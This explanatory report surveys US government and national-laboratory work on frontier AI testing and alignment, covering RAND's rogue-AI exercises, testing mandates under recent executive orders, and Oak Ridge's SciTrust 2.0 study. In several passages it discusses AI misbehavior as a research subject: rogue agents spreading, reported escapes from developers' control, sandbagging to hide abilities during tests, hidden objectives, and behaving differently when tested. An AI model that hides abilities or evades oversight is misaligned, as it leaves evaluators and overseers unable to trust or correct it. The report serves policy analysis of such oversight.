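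The response players preferred depended heavily on whom they blamed. Measures that made sense against China were incompatible with those for terrorists or a rogue AI. Many players thought current capabilities would be insufficient, and an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread widely. They wanted the government to be able to analyze an unfamiliar model quickly, although many noted that most people with the skills to do this work at AI companies. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan written before the crisis.

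These exercises can reveal missing plans, but they cannot show how likely the scenario is, because the researchers wrote it. The need for rapid analysis suggests a practical role for cleared centers. A laboratory that had already studied how frontier models behave could help identify a rogue model, but it would need to hire the right people in advance.

RAND followed its earlier biological-risk work, a 2024 attack-planning test and Brent and McKelvey's 2025 paper, with a study of legal and policy measures. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts on which measures would best prevent disasters such as bioweapon misuse and loss of control. They used the Delphi method, in which experts normally answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' responses. *Winning the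 AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) assumes that some damaging incidents will happen anyway and argues that the country should prepare to recover from them.

Private gifts paid for the study of model weights, and Smith and colleagues used gifts and RAND's own operating income for their exercises. By contrast, RAND's Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, an FFRDC, wrote the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) for the Department of Homeland Security after Congress required it. The assessment covered AI alongside dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, and found that AI was likely to make several of the others worse. An FFRDC can therefore study loss of control when a sponsor asks, but donors let RAND go into more detail without waiting for a request.

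### How much of this is alignment research?

The table sorts the main programs by funding, public access and type of work.

| Work | Who pays | What the public can read | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's ATLAS and incident sharing | Member companies, at least in part | The catalogue, but not the restricted reports | Support for security testing |
| SEI's AISIRT | Government sponsors, including Defense and Homeland Security | Notices about flaws after disclosure | Security testing and response |
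| RAND's security levels for weights | Donors | The full report | Policy analysis of security |
| RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises | Donors and RAND's operating income | The full report | Policy analysis |
| RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* | Homeland Security | The full report | Policy analysis |

None of these programs runs experiments like Anthropic's test with a hidden objective. RAND's loss-of-control work is on the closest subject, and SEI's reporting system could collect useful examples of bad behavior.

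An experiment at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, another defense FFRDC, is better described as alignment research. Engineers sometimes write the rules for a robot or software agent in formal logic, assuming that people can then check whether it will behave as intended. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann tested this assumption on 62 people. Participants saw sets of rules for an agent in a simple game of capture the flag and judged whether the rules would keep the agent out of danger and let it finish its task.

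On average, participants were right only 45 percent of the time. They tended to approve faulty rules, and those with training in formal methods were especially likely to be overconfident. The agent was far simpler than a frontier model, and the experiment did not involve a model with aims of its own. But the result is relevant to any plan that relies on a human expert to approve an AI system's behavior.

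### The dispute over RAND's donors

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a major funder of work on AI risk. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million for technology policy training and research. It added $10.5 million that October, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Other gifts included $14 million for biosecurity, $6 million for a center on technology and security policy, and $2.5 million in May 2025. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend all five gifts, which total $38.5 million.

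The dispute began with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to give the government safety information about powerful models. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft the order. *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (DailyAI, 2023) summarized Politico's report and the concern about Open Philanthropy's money. One AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone beyond technical help and become an "influence operation". Liberty Nation, an opinion site, repeated the remark.

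In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to Matheny to demand details. Cruz argued that the order favored established AI companies and contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress. He also described Matheny as a member of the trust that oversees Anthropic, although Matheny had stepped down in December 2023. Cruz incorrectly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, but there was a financial connection through Moskovitz, a major early investor in Anthropic. He moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

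President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the criticism continued. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, a former defense official accused Matheny of placing people pessimistic about AI in government and its contractors. A RAND spokesperson replied that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order and that researchers had provided technical expertise because policymakers asked for it. The spokesperson also said that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI, and that much of its work supported Trump's own AI plan. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, made similar criticisms of Open Philanthropy, which told Fortune (2025) that it supported nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognized.

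Smith and colleagues write that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations," and neither Cruz's letter nor the press reports show a donor changing a result. But donors can affect what RAND studies. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests." Government sponsors can also affect what it studies, since they are less likely to pay for research that criticizes them. Donor funding would matter for proposals to make FFRDCs assessors of frontier models, because a company or politician who disliked an assessment could point to the parent organization's donors.

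Most of RAND's income comes from sources other than donors. RAND's *How We're Funded*, updated in October 2026, reports revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal year 2025. Contributions and foundations provided $91.4 million, or 19 percent, for work on all subjects. Private companies provided less than 1 percent, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears among those that commissioned projects worth $100,000 or more.

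### The vulnerability list that nearly lost its funding

Federal money can disappear too. MITRE runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which gives each publicly known software flaw a unique number that security teams around the world use to make sure they are talking about the same flaw. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, pays for the program.

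On April 15, 2025, MITRE confirmed that its CVE contract would lapse the next day. It told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the CVE website would stay up but would list no new flaws. A MITRE official warned of damage to national vulnerability databases, security products and critical infrastructure. CISA extended the contract by 11 months that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The next day, a new nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, announced its launch to support the program's future, according to Government Technology. SC Media found that many security professionals still worried about the program's reputation and long-term reliability.

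The service never stopped, and its funding has since become more secure. In January 2026, program officials told the CVE board that there would be "no funding cliff in March", when the extension was due to end. CISA told CSO, a security magazine, that the program was fully funded. In July the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) recorded a large international meeting on AI and vulnerabilities.

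The episode is still a warning for AI safety work at these centers. One late contract decision nearly halted CVE, even though it had existed for 25 years and had users in almost every industry. SEI uses CVE numbers when it alerts companies to AI flaws, and MITRE presented its AI incident-sharing service as a counterpart to CVE. A new public database of alignment failures would have far fewer users to defend it, so it would probably need more than one source of funding.

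## Who tests frontier models for the US government since June 2026?

The National Security Agency (NSA) now has the central role in federal testing of frontier models. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, the agency's director decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to need special handling before release. The Commerce Department's testing center still tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In October 2024, the Department of Energy (DOE) received a written assignment to test models for nuclear dangers, but Trump rescinded it three days after signing the June order. DOE's laboratories can still run these tests, but no public presidential document now requires them to.

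### How the work was divided in 2024

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within its standards agency, NIST, to test frontier models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That year, the Department of Energy (DOE), which had the nuclear experts and the secure facilities, also agreed to work with the institute.

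President Biden then assigned the work by subject in National Security Memorandum 25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024). The institute became the companies' main government contact. All the tests were voluntary for the companies.

| Subject | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | AI Safety Institute | NSA |
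| Nuclear and radiological weapons | DOE, mainly through NNSA | DOE, mainly through NNSA |
| Chemical and biological weapons | AI Safety Institute | A DOE pilot project, after joint planning with Homeland Security and the institute |
| Harmful autonomous behavior | AI Safety Institute | No agency assigned |

The last row is the closest to alignment. The institute had to test whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other dangerous models. Even this test covered only a model's capabilities, not what it would choose to do, and DOE had no part in it.

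NNSA's instructions were much more detailed and gave it 120 days to develop a way to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear dangers. The work had to include computer systems for classified and unclassified tests, automated tests that staff would keep up to date, an interface for human red-teamers, and the technical and legal means to bring in a company's model quickly and securely. DOE then had to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of NNSA receiving it.

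The evaluations had to cover unmodified models and, where appropriate, models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of examples. Testing fine-tuned models was meant to show how dangerous a modified model could become, but retraining can also expose an ability that a model is hiding, as in the invented power-grid example. If NNSA obtained permission to retrain frontier models under this provision, it had one of the main tools for studying sandbagging. The public accounts of its work with Anthropic mention only questioning.

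DOE also had to send the president an assessment at least once a year. In it, DOE would summarize the findings on each model, recommend any corrective action, including steps to protect Restricted Data, and judge whether the test methods were good enough. Under a separate clause, DOE and seven other agencies had to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness, such as interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

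The deadlines for all of this fell after Trump took office in January 2025. He revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day but left Memorandum 25 in force for more than 16 months. NNSA was still evaluating Claude in August 2025, so at least some of the nuclear work went ahead. If DOE wrote the annual assessments, it sent them to the president and did not publish them.

In November 2024 the institute also started a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its members included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories. They were to share experts and facilities, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Only three of the 17 national laboratories design or engineer nuclear weapons, so at least seven of the ten in TRAINS do not. The taskforce therefore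 gave laboratories with no weapons mission a way to join federal testing on subjects such as biology and critical infrastructure. The two presidential documents of June 2026 do not mention TRAINS.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept it as AI companies' main contact for testing. In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

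The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. The May agreements filled much of the gap in coverage. They did not give CAISI its own nuclear weapons experts, so CAISI still needed NNSA for classified nuclear questions. The total of 40 evaluations does not show how often a laboratory took part.

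### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave three departments 60 days to set up a new testing system: the Treasury, the Department of War (through NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult several other offices, including NIST, CAISI's parent. The process works as follows:

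1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber abilities, and set a threshold.
2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model under development is above the threshold.
3. The NSA director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model."
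4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners."
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, which get early access partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. For example, if a company planned to give a model to selected banks and power companies on October 31, the government could have it from October 1, and everyone else might wait until December. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order does not set a time limit for deciding whether a model is covered.

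A developer can decline to take part. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for releasing a model, so a bad benchmark result does not by itself let NSA stop a release. But companies may feel they have little choice. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. Other developers could reasonably conclude that letting the government see a model early is safer.

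Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026. Google announced on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

The order does not mention DOE or any national laboratory. The agencies in charge may coordinate with others "as appropriate," so NSA could ask a laboratory for help. One likely reason for the omission is that the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, which are NSA's specialty. A model that was very good at designing nuclear weapons but poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. A frontier model that is very good at hacking will often have advanced scientific abilities too, but the order does not assign anyone to test those.

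The omission matters less for the defense centers. An FFRDC normally gets its work from its sponsor, so it can contribute under an order that names only the sponsor. NSA sponsors a laboratory run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, and the Defense and Homeland Security departments sponsor centers run by MITRE. MITRE has published tests of how well models carry out cyberattacks. Any of these centers could be working on the classified benchmark, although nothing in the order indicates that they are.

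The order also created a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, NSA, CISA and private companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The Software Engineering Institute and MITRE's vulnerability program already do similar work. The order mentions neither organization, but some involvement is likely because CISA pays for MITRE's program.

The Congressional Research Service says the order appears to shift the focus from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks. The benchmark's design supports this reading. It measures how much a model could contribute to a cyberattack, but not whether the model is inclined to start one without instructions.

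### NSPM-11 and the Energy Secretary

On June 5, Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI by the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. In contrast to the executive order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Energy Secretary a part in several tasks:

| Task | Energy Secretary's part | Deadline (2026) |
|---|---|---|
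| Partnerships with companies to protect their AI technology | Joint lead with the Secretary of War, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director | October 3 |
| Exchanges of data and models between agencies | Joint lead with the same three officials | October 3 |
| A plan for secure computing facilities, including an AI test range | Coordinates with the White House offices in charge | September 3 |
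| A strategy for AI risk management and basic security practices | Coordinates with the defense and intelligence officials in charge | October 3 |
| AI for national security missions, through the Genesis Mission | Lead | None |
| Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | None | October 3 |

The partnerships are meant to secure American AI, including against "malicious distillation attacks," in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers. The agencies may share intelligence about threats with willing companies, help vet their staff, improve the security of data centers, or do security research that the companies cannot do alone. They may also hold joint red-team exercises. Given this focus on security, the exercises would most likely test whether outsiders could steal or copy a model, although the wording could also cover tests of the model's own abilities.

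The weapons laboratories would be useful partners for this because Los Alamos has experience keeping o3 on an isolated network. The work could also teach laboratory staff how companies store and use model weights, but it would not necessarily give them permission to experiment on a model.

The test range could be more important for alignment research, because researchers could use it to observe how AI agents behave on realistic military or intelligence tasks without endangering real systems. NSPM-11 makes the range subject to available funding and does not specify a location. A DOE laboratory is a plausible host because DOE has supercomputers and experience with closed networks.

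NSPM-11 gives DOE no formal part in deciding what counts as a standard test for national security AI. Under its clause on testing methods, NSA and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods of testing, evaluation, verification and validation to the White House for review before publication "where appropriate." Those methods could include nuclear tests that NNSA developed. NSPM-11 also contains a clause on steerability research but puts no agency in charge of it.

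### Did NNSA's testing mandate survive?

NSPM-11 rescinds and replaces Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. Its public text does not require NNSA to test frontier models for nuclear dangers. It also drops the 30-day limit for evaluations, the annual assessment for the president, and the DOE pilot project on chemical and biological tests. The public mandate for this testing therefore ended on June 5, 2026.

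A secret testing assignment may exist. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues within 90 days (by September 3), and testing AI models for nuclear risks would fit that description. But Biden's memorandum set out NNSA's testing role publicly, even though it also had a classified annex.

NNSA can probably continue testing frontier models without a presidential mandate. It was red-teaming Claude before Memorandum 25 existed, and NSPM-11 does not reduce departments' powers under existing law. The Atomic Energy Act still makes DOE responsible for Restricted Data. DOE also listed adversarial testing against weapons threats among its AI activities in May 2026.

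The main change is that NNSA has more discretion. Until June, an official who wanted to cut the tests had to consider how DOE would complete its next assessment for the president. That official could now move the staff to Genesis, which NSPM-11 does assign to DOE, without breaking any public instruction. Little has changed for the companies, since Biden's memorandum never required them to submit a model. NNSA is probably still testing some models, but the number will depend on its budget and on which developers are interested.

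### The unpublished framework

The White House completed the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 by its August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that officials had decided not to publish the framework and that only participating companies would see the details.

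Some of the framework's content leaked. It defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to sources quoted in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). This excludes models that anyone can download, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art." "National security risks" sounds broader than the executive order's cyber threshold and might include nuclear or biological dangers. If so, the government would have a reason to involve NNSA, but outsiders cannot check.

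Open models are excluded, but the laboratories are well placed to test them. NNSA does not need a developer's cooperation to test a model whose weights are public, and it can retrain the model as much as it likes. Memorandum 25 had directed NNSA to prepare for testing such models. A nuclear filter is also hardest to enforce on them.

On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and on September 1 it sued. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers can use them, with no oversight from Congress. The first claim goes further than the text of the order, which gives the government no power to block a release. The second is stronger, because the government does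 help choose the trusted partners, and early access to a powerful cyber model gives a company an advantage over those without it.

The two sides reached an agreement in September about producing documents. The administration then declined to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its letter of October 30 came with an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article from a small site that tracks AI disputes, describes the contents:

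- The framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24.
- Another 28 records, totaling 46 pages, that tell AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model.

The last group runs from June 25 to September 17, so the government was approving partners more than a month before it finished the framework.

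The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information. In August, The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Officials may have classified the framework later, or The Next Web's description may have been wrong. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

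The case provides little evidence about the laboratories. The defendants are two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments. DOE is not a defendant, which is consistent with its absence from the executive order, but Protect Democracy chose the defendants without having seen the framework. The government says it took the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. Livermore and other laboratories are customers of AI companies, so a laboratory could be one of the trusted partners. It would then have early use of a covered model, probably for defense, but would not necessarily be testing it for the government.

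### From CAISI to CAISSI

CAISI became less open in the same period. The administration ordered it to stop publishing its evaluations, and Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected. Congress started asking about the missing reports in August, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. In November, an Associated Press investigation, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the center had still not resumed publication.

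The center has also had trouble keeping a director. One was fired in April 2026 after only days in the job, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the acting director.

In its latest name change, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed the White House's September 29 order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

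Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings inconvenient for the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. Because CAISSI no longer publishes its evaluations, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had altered them.

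CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In fiscal year 2024, MITRE's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which also works for NIST, spent more than twice CAISSI's budget on federally funded research, and the three weapons laboratories spent about a thousand times CAISSI's budget. CAISSI therefore has good reason to borrow experts and computers from the laboratories, and TRAINS was designed to let it do so.

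CAISSI also works with private companies. In October, Scale AI, which sells data and testing services, published DualChem, a set of tests to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the company's first benchmark from the partnership. CAISSI's partners can evidently publish some of their work. DOE had been asked in Memorandum 25 to provide facilities for classified tests in fields including chemistry, but the Scale project shows that part of the testing does not require a national laboratory.

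### The Super Intelligence task force

The White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies on the same day as the "Super Intelligence" order. Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control. That concern is closer to alignment than the cyber benchmark is, since it was about the systems' own behavior as well as how people might misuse them.

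On October 4, Trump announced the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

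The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also told companies to report incidents in which their systems go wrong, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

In early December the task force met the six companies that had signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had set no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that each company has now accepted:

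| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is complying |

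The commitments remain voluntary, and an auditor has no deadline. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies were keeping to the accord.

The centers have no announced part in this. Stan names officials from the defense, personnel and consumer protection agencies and the White House science office as attending the December meeting, but none from DOE. One attendee, Emil Michael, runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, which sponsors many of the defense centers and could ask them to advise the task force.

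The ban on competing with private firms also makes an FFRDC an unlikely outside auditor, although RAND or MITRE could bid for such a contract outside their FFRDCs. Any auditor without cleared weapons experts will face the problem OpenAI described in its o1 report. Such an auditor can confirm that a company tested a model for nuclear dangers but cannot check the grading.

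## Do the national laboratories already do alignment research?

DOE's laboratories have no formal place in the testing system that Executive Order 14409 created, but their scientists publish a good deal of research on AI safety. Most of it is about whether models give scientists correct answers or whether outsiders can attack the models. A smaller amount involves examining models' internals to explain their behavior. Studies of models that deceive people or pursue aims nobody intended are hard to find. There is some official demand for more research. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, directs agencies to prioritize research on making AI "steerable" and "controllable", though neither word means quite the same as "aligned".

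### What the laboratories publish

Alignment papers from the laboratories are difficult to count because the preprint server arXiv matches searches to a paper's subject, not to its authors' employer. About ten searches by laboratory name, or by the contract wording that laboratories print on their papers, found only a handful of relevant studies. The searches covered Livermore, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Sandia and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, but not Pacific Northwest, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory or DOE's own publication database. The laboratories' web pages supplied more examples. Classified work would not appear in any of these places. The examples therefore show what kinds of research exist but not how much, and the searches may have missed work on topics that seem to be absent.

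The best-known work is testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, because NNSA and Los Alamos did it with Anthropic and OpenAI. Oak Ridge has a center for research on AI's resistance to attack, and scientists at Argonne have catalogued ways someone could sabotage AI used in research.

Livermore and Oak Ridge both study reliability. In 2024, researchers at Livermore and several universities studied compression, which makes a model smaller and faster to run. According to Livermore, compression methods often favor performance over trustworthy results. The team applied five of these methods to leading language models and measured the effect on various aspects of trustworthiness. That effect matters in practice to a laboratory that wants to run a model on its own computers.

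Interpretability research is closer to alignment. LLNL's *Scientific ML* page mentions new research that applies sparse autoencoders and concept bottlenecks to foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks). A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features, some of which people can recognize. A concept bottleneck makes a model base its answer on named concepts that a person can check. Alignment researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for hidden aims, but a scientist might use the same tool to learn why a model predicts that a material will crack.

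The Lincoln Laboratory searches found one relevant paper, on how people use explanations. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) proposes using language models as devil's advocates, which would both put an explanation of an AI system's behavior into plain words and challenge it. It complements the laboratory's earlier experiment in which people approved faulty rules for a simple agent. The paper carries Lincoln Laboratory's usual contract notice and a statement that officials approved it for public release.

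The searches found no study from a DOE laboratory mainly about deception or unintended aims. Livermore's papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026 give a rough idea of the mix of topics. Of the ten papers the lab lists, one has interpretability in its title. Others are about long chains of reasoning, formally verified computer code, watermarks for private datasets and how drug molecules bind to proteins. None of the titles mentions deception, although a paper may cover more than its title shows.

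Pacific Northwest listed one poster at the same conference, on policy. In it, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz argue that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control research to reduce the risks of military AI. In the summary in PNNL's *International Conference on Machine Learning 2026*, they add that the field's frequent focus on superintelligent AI may not adequately address the more immediate military problems.

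The laboratories use the word "aligning", but often in a broader sense. LLNL's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery* profiles Bhavya Kailkhura, who leads work on safe and responsible AI at the laboratory's Data Science Institute. Kailkhura's team develops methods for testing AI models and "aligning" them with goals in science and national security. That could include alignment research, but it could also mean adapting a general model to give better answers about explosives. Kailkhura describes risks from adversaries who exploit a system and users who misunderstand it, but also warns that AI failures "could behave in unfamiliar ways" and that people may be unprepared if they do not work on the problem now.

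### Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research

Oak Ridge has gone furthest in giving the subject its own organization. When ORNL announced the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER), it said the center would address threats already present as governments and industries adopted AI. The center's director, Edmon Begoli, said in GovCIO's *Energy Researchers Aim For Holistic Approach to AI Issues* that these were problems "nobody is truly systematically looking at."

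CAISER examines the whole system around a model, including the hardware, data suppliers, connections to physical equipment and human operators. ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* names two of the center's tools. Photon uses the laboratory's largest supercomputers to look for weaknesses in AI models, and Lantern is an interactive collection of attacks. The center also tests AI for cyber defense on a range that simulates malware, and works on satellite images, drones and the monitoring of nuclear proliferation. ORNL's page is promotional and gives no results.

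Everything on this list assumes an adversary, but some of the equipment would suit alignment research. Suppose a model misbehaves without an adversary's prompting in one task out of 10,000. A tester would need to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. Frontier, Oak Ridge's supercomputer, could finish them quickly by running many copies of the model in parallel. The laboratory would need the model's weights to do this, and someone would have to decide in advance what counts as misbehavior. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

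### SciTrust 2.0

The most thorough of the published studies, *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025), comes from three other researchers at Oak Ridge. It examines how far scientists can trust language models in research, comparing three general models from industry with four trained specifically for science, including Oak Ridge's own FORGE-L. The tests covered truthfulness, resistance to altered questions, safety and research ethics.

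The researchers combined existing tests with new ones. For chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, they gave review articles to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote questions and answers, then critiqued and revised them in two rounds. Ten scientists rated samples from each stage and preferred the final versions. For the ethics test, another OpenAI model wrote scenarios in eight areas, such as animal testing and research with both peaceful and harmful uses. The researchers checked the scenarios by hand, then asked each model being tested whether the behavior described was ethical.

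The table shows some of the results as percentages. The first column shows how often a model correctly answered questions about dangerous biology. A higher score means it has more knowledge that someone could misuse. The second shows how often a model produced harmful content when asked about chemical and biological weapons or drugs. The last two show how often two automatic detectors flagged chemistry answers as made up.

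| Model | Dangerous biology | Harmful answers | Ethics of dual-use research | Made-up answers, detector A | Made-up answers, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 87 | 0 | 99 | 7 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84 | 4 | 99 | 23 | 91 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66 | 14 | 99 | 45 | 61 |
| FORGE-L | 12 | 70 | 45 | 45 | 86 |
| SciGLM-6B | 48 | 92 | 79 | 51 | 73 |
| Darwin 1.5-7B | 37 | 14 | 58 | 50 | 73 |
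| Galactica-120B | 63 | 56 | 52 | 54 | 68 |

The industry models had the most knowledge of dangerous biology but rarely gave harmful answers about weapons, while three of the four science models gave such answers more than half the time. Herron and colleagues conclude that general industry models may currently serve researchers better than specialized ones. They attribute part of the difference to the alignment techniques companies use in training. This is plausible, but the companies also used far more data, and the study did not separate the two causes.

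Some of the figures are uncertain. Claude's 4 percent is one harmful answer out of 28 requests, and o4-mini's zero out of 28 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent. The two detectors of made-up answers give such different results for Claude that at least one must be badly wrong. GPT-4o also graded the written answers to questions it had generated. It gave its highest marks to o4-mini, another OpenAI model, while a simple comparison of wording with the reference answers favored Claude. The o4-mini answers may well have been better, but a grader from the same company might also score a familiar style higher.

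A low score can also mean that the prompt did not make clear what kind of answer was wanted. Llama 4 Scout scored 31 percent on one set of science questions, and 97 percent once the researchers included two worked examples in the prompt. The format of the questions, rather than sandbagging, probably caused the low score. A security tester who saw only that score could badly underestimate the model's abilities.

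The ethics test is the closest to alignment, but it measures only whether a model can recognize unethical research, not whether the model would avoid it. To test behavior, researchers could have a model run a simulated experiment in which following the safety rules would spoil the result, then check whether it followed them and honestly reported what it did. *SciTrust 2.0* has no such test. Its seven models are also all well behind the best available at the end of 2026.

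### A model that the laboratory trained itself

FORGE-L, a model with 25.6 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, is of particular interest because Oak Ridge made it. The laboratory trained it on the Frontier supercomputer, using 257 billion tokens from more than 200 million scientific articles. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on roughly 40 trillion tokens, over 150 times as many.

On the easiest set of science questions, FORGE-L got 15 percent right without examples and 26 percent with two, while the best industry models got 97 or 98 percent. On research ethics, it did about as well as a coin toss. Its apparent strengths are doubtful too. The researchers found it comparatively resistant to altered questions, but it had few correct answers to lose. They also took its low score on dangerous knowledge as a sign that it would be harder to misuse, which is probably true. This lack of knowledge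 also makes its 70 percent rate of harmful answers less alarming, since those answers are unlikely to be much help.

One large advantage of a model like FORGE-L for alignment research is that the laboratory has the weights and knows what went into the training data. The same kind of access let three teams find the hidden objective in Anthropic's 2025 experiment. But the behaviors that worry alignment researchers most, such as hiding an ability during a test, require a fairly capable model. The model to which Oak Ridge had complete access was weak, and the laboratory could not examine the internal workings of the two strongest models in its study.

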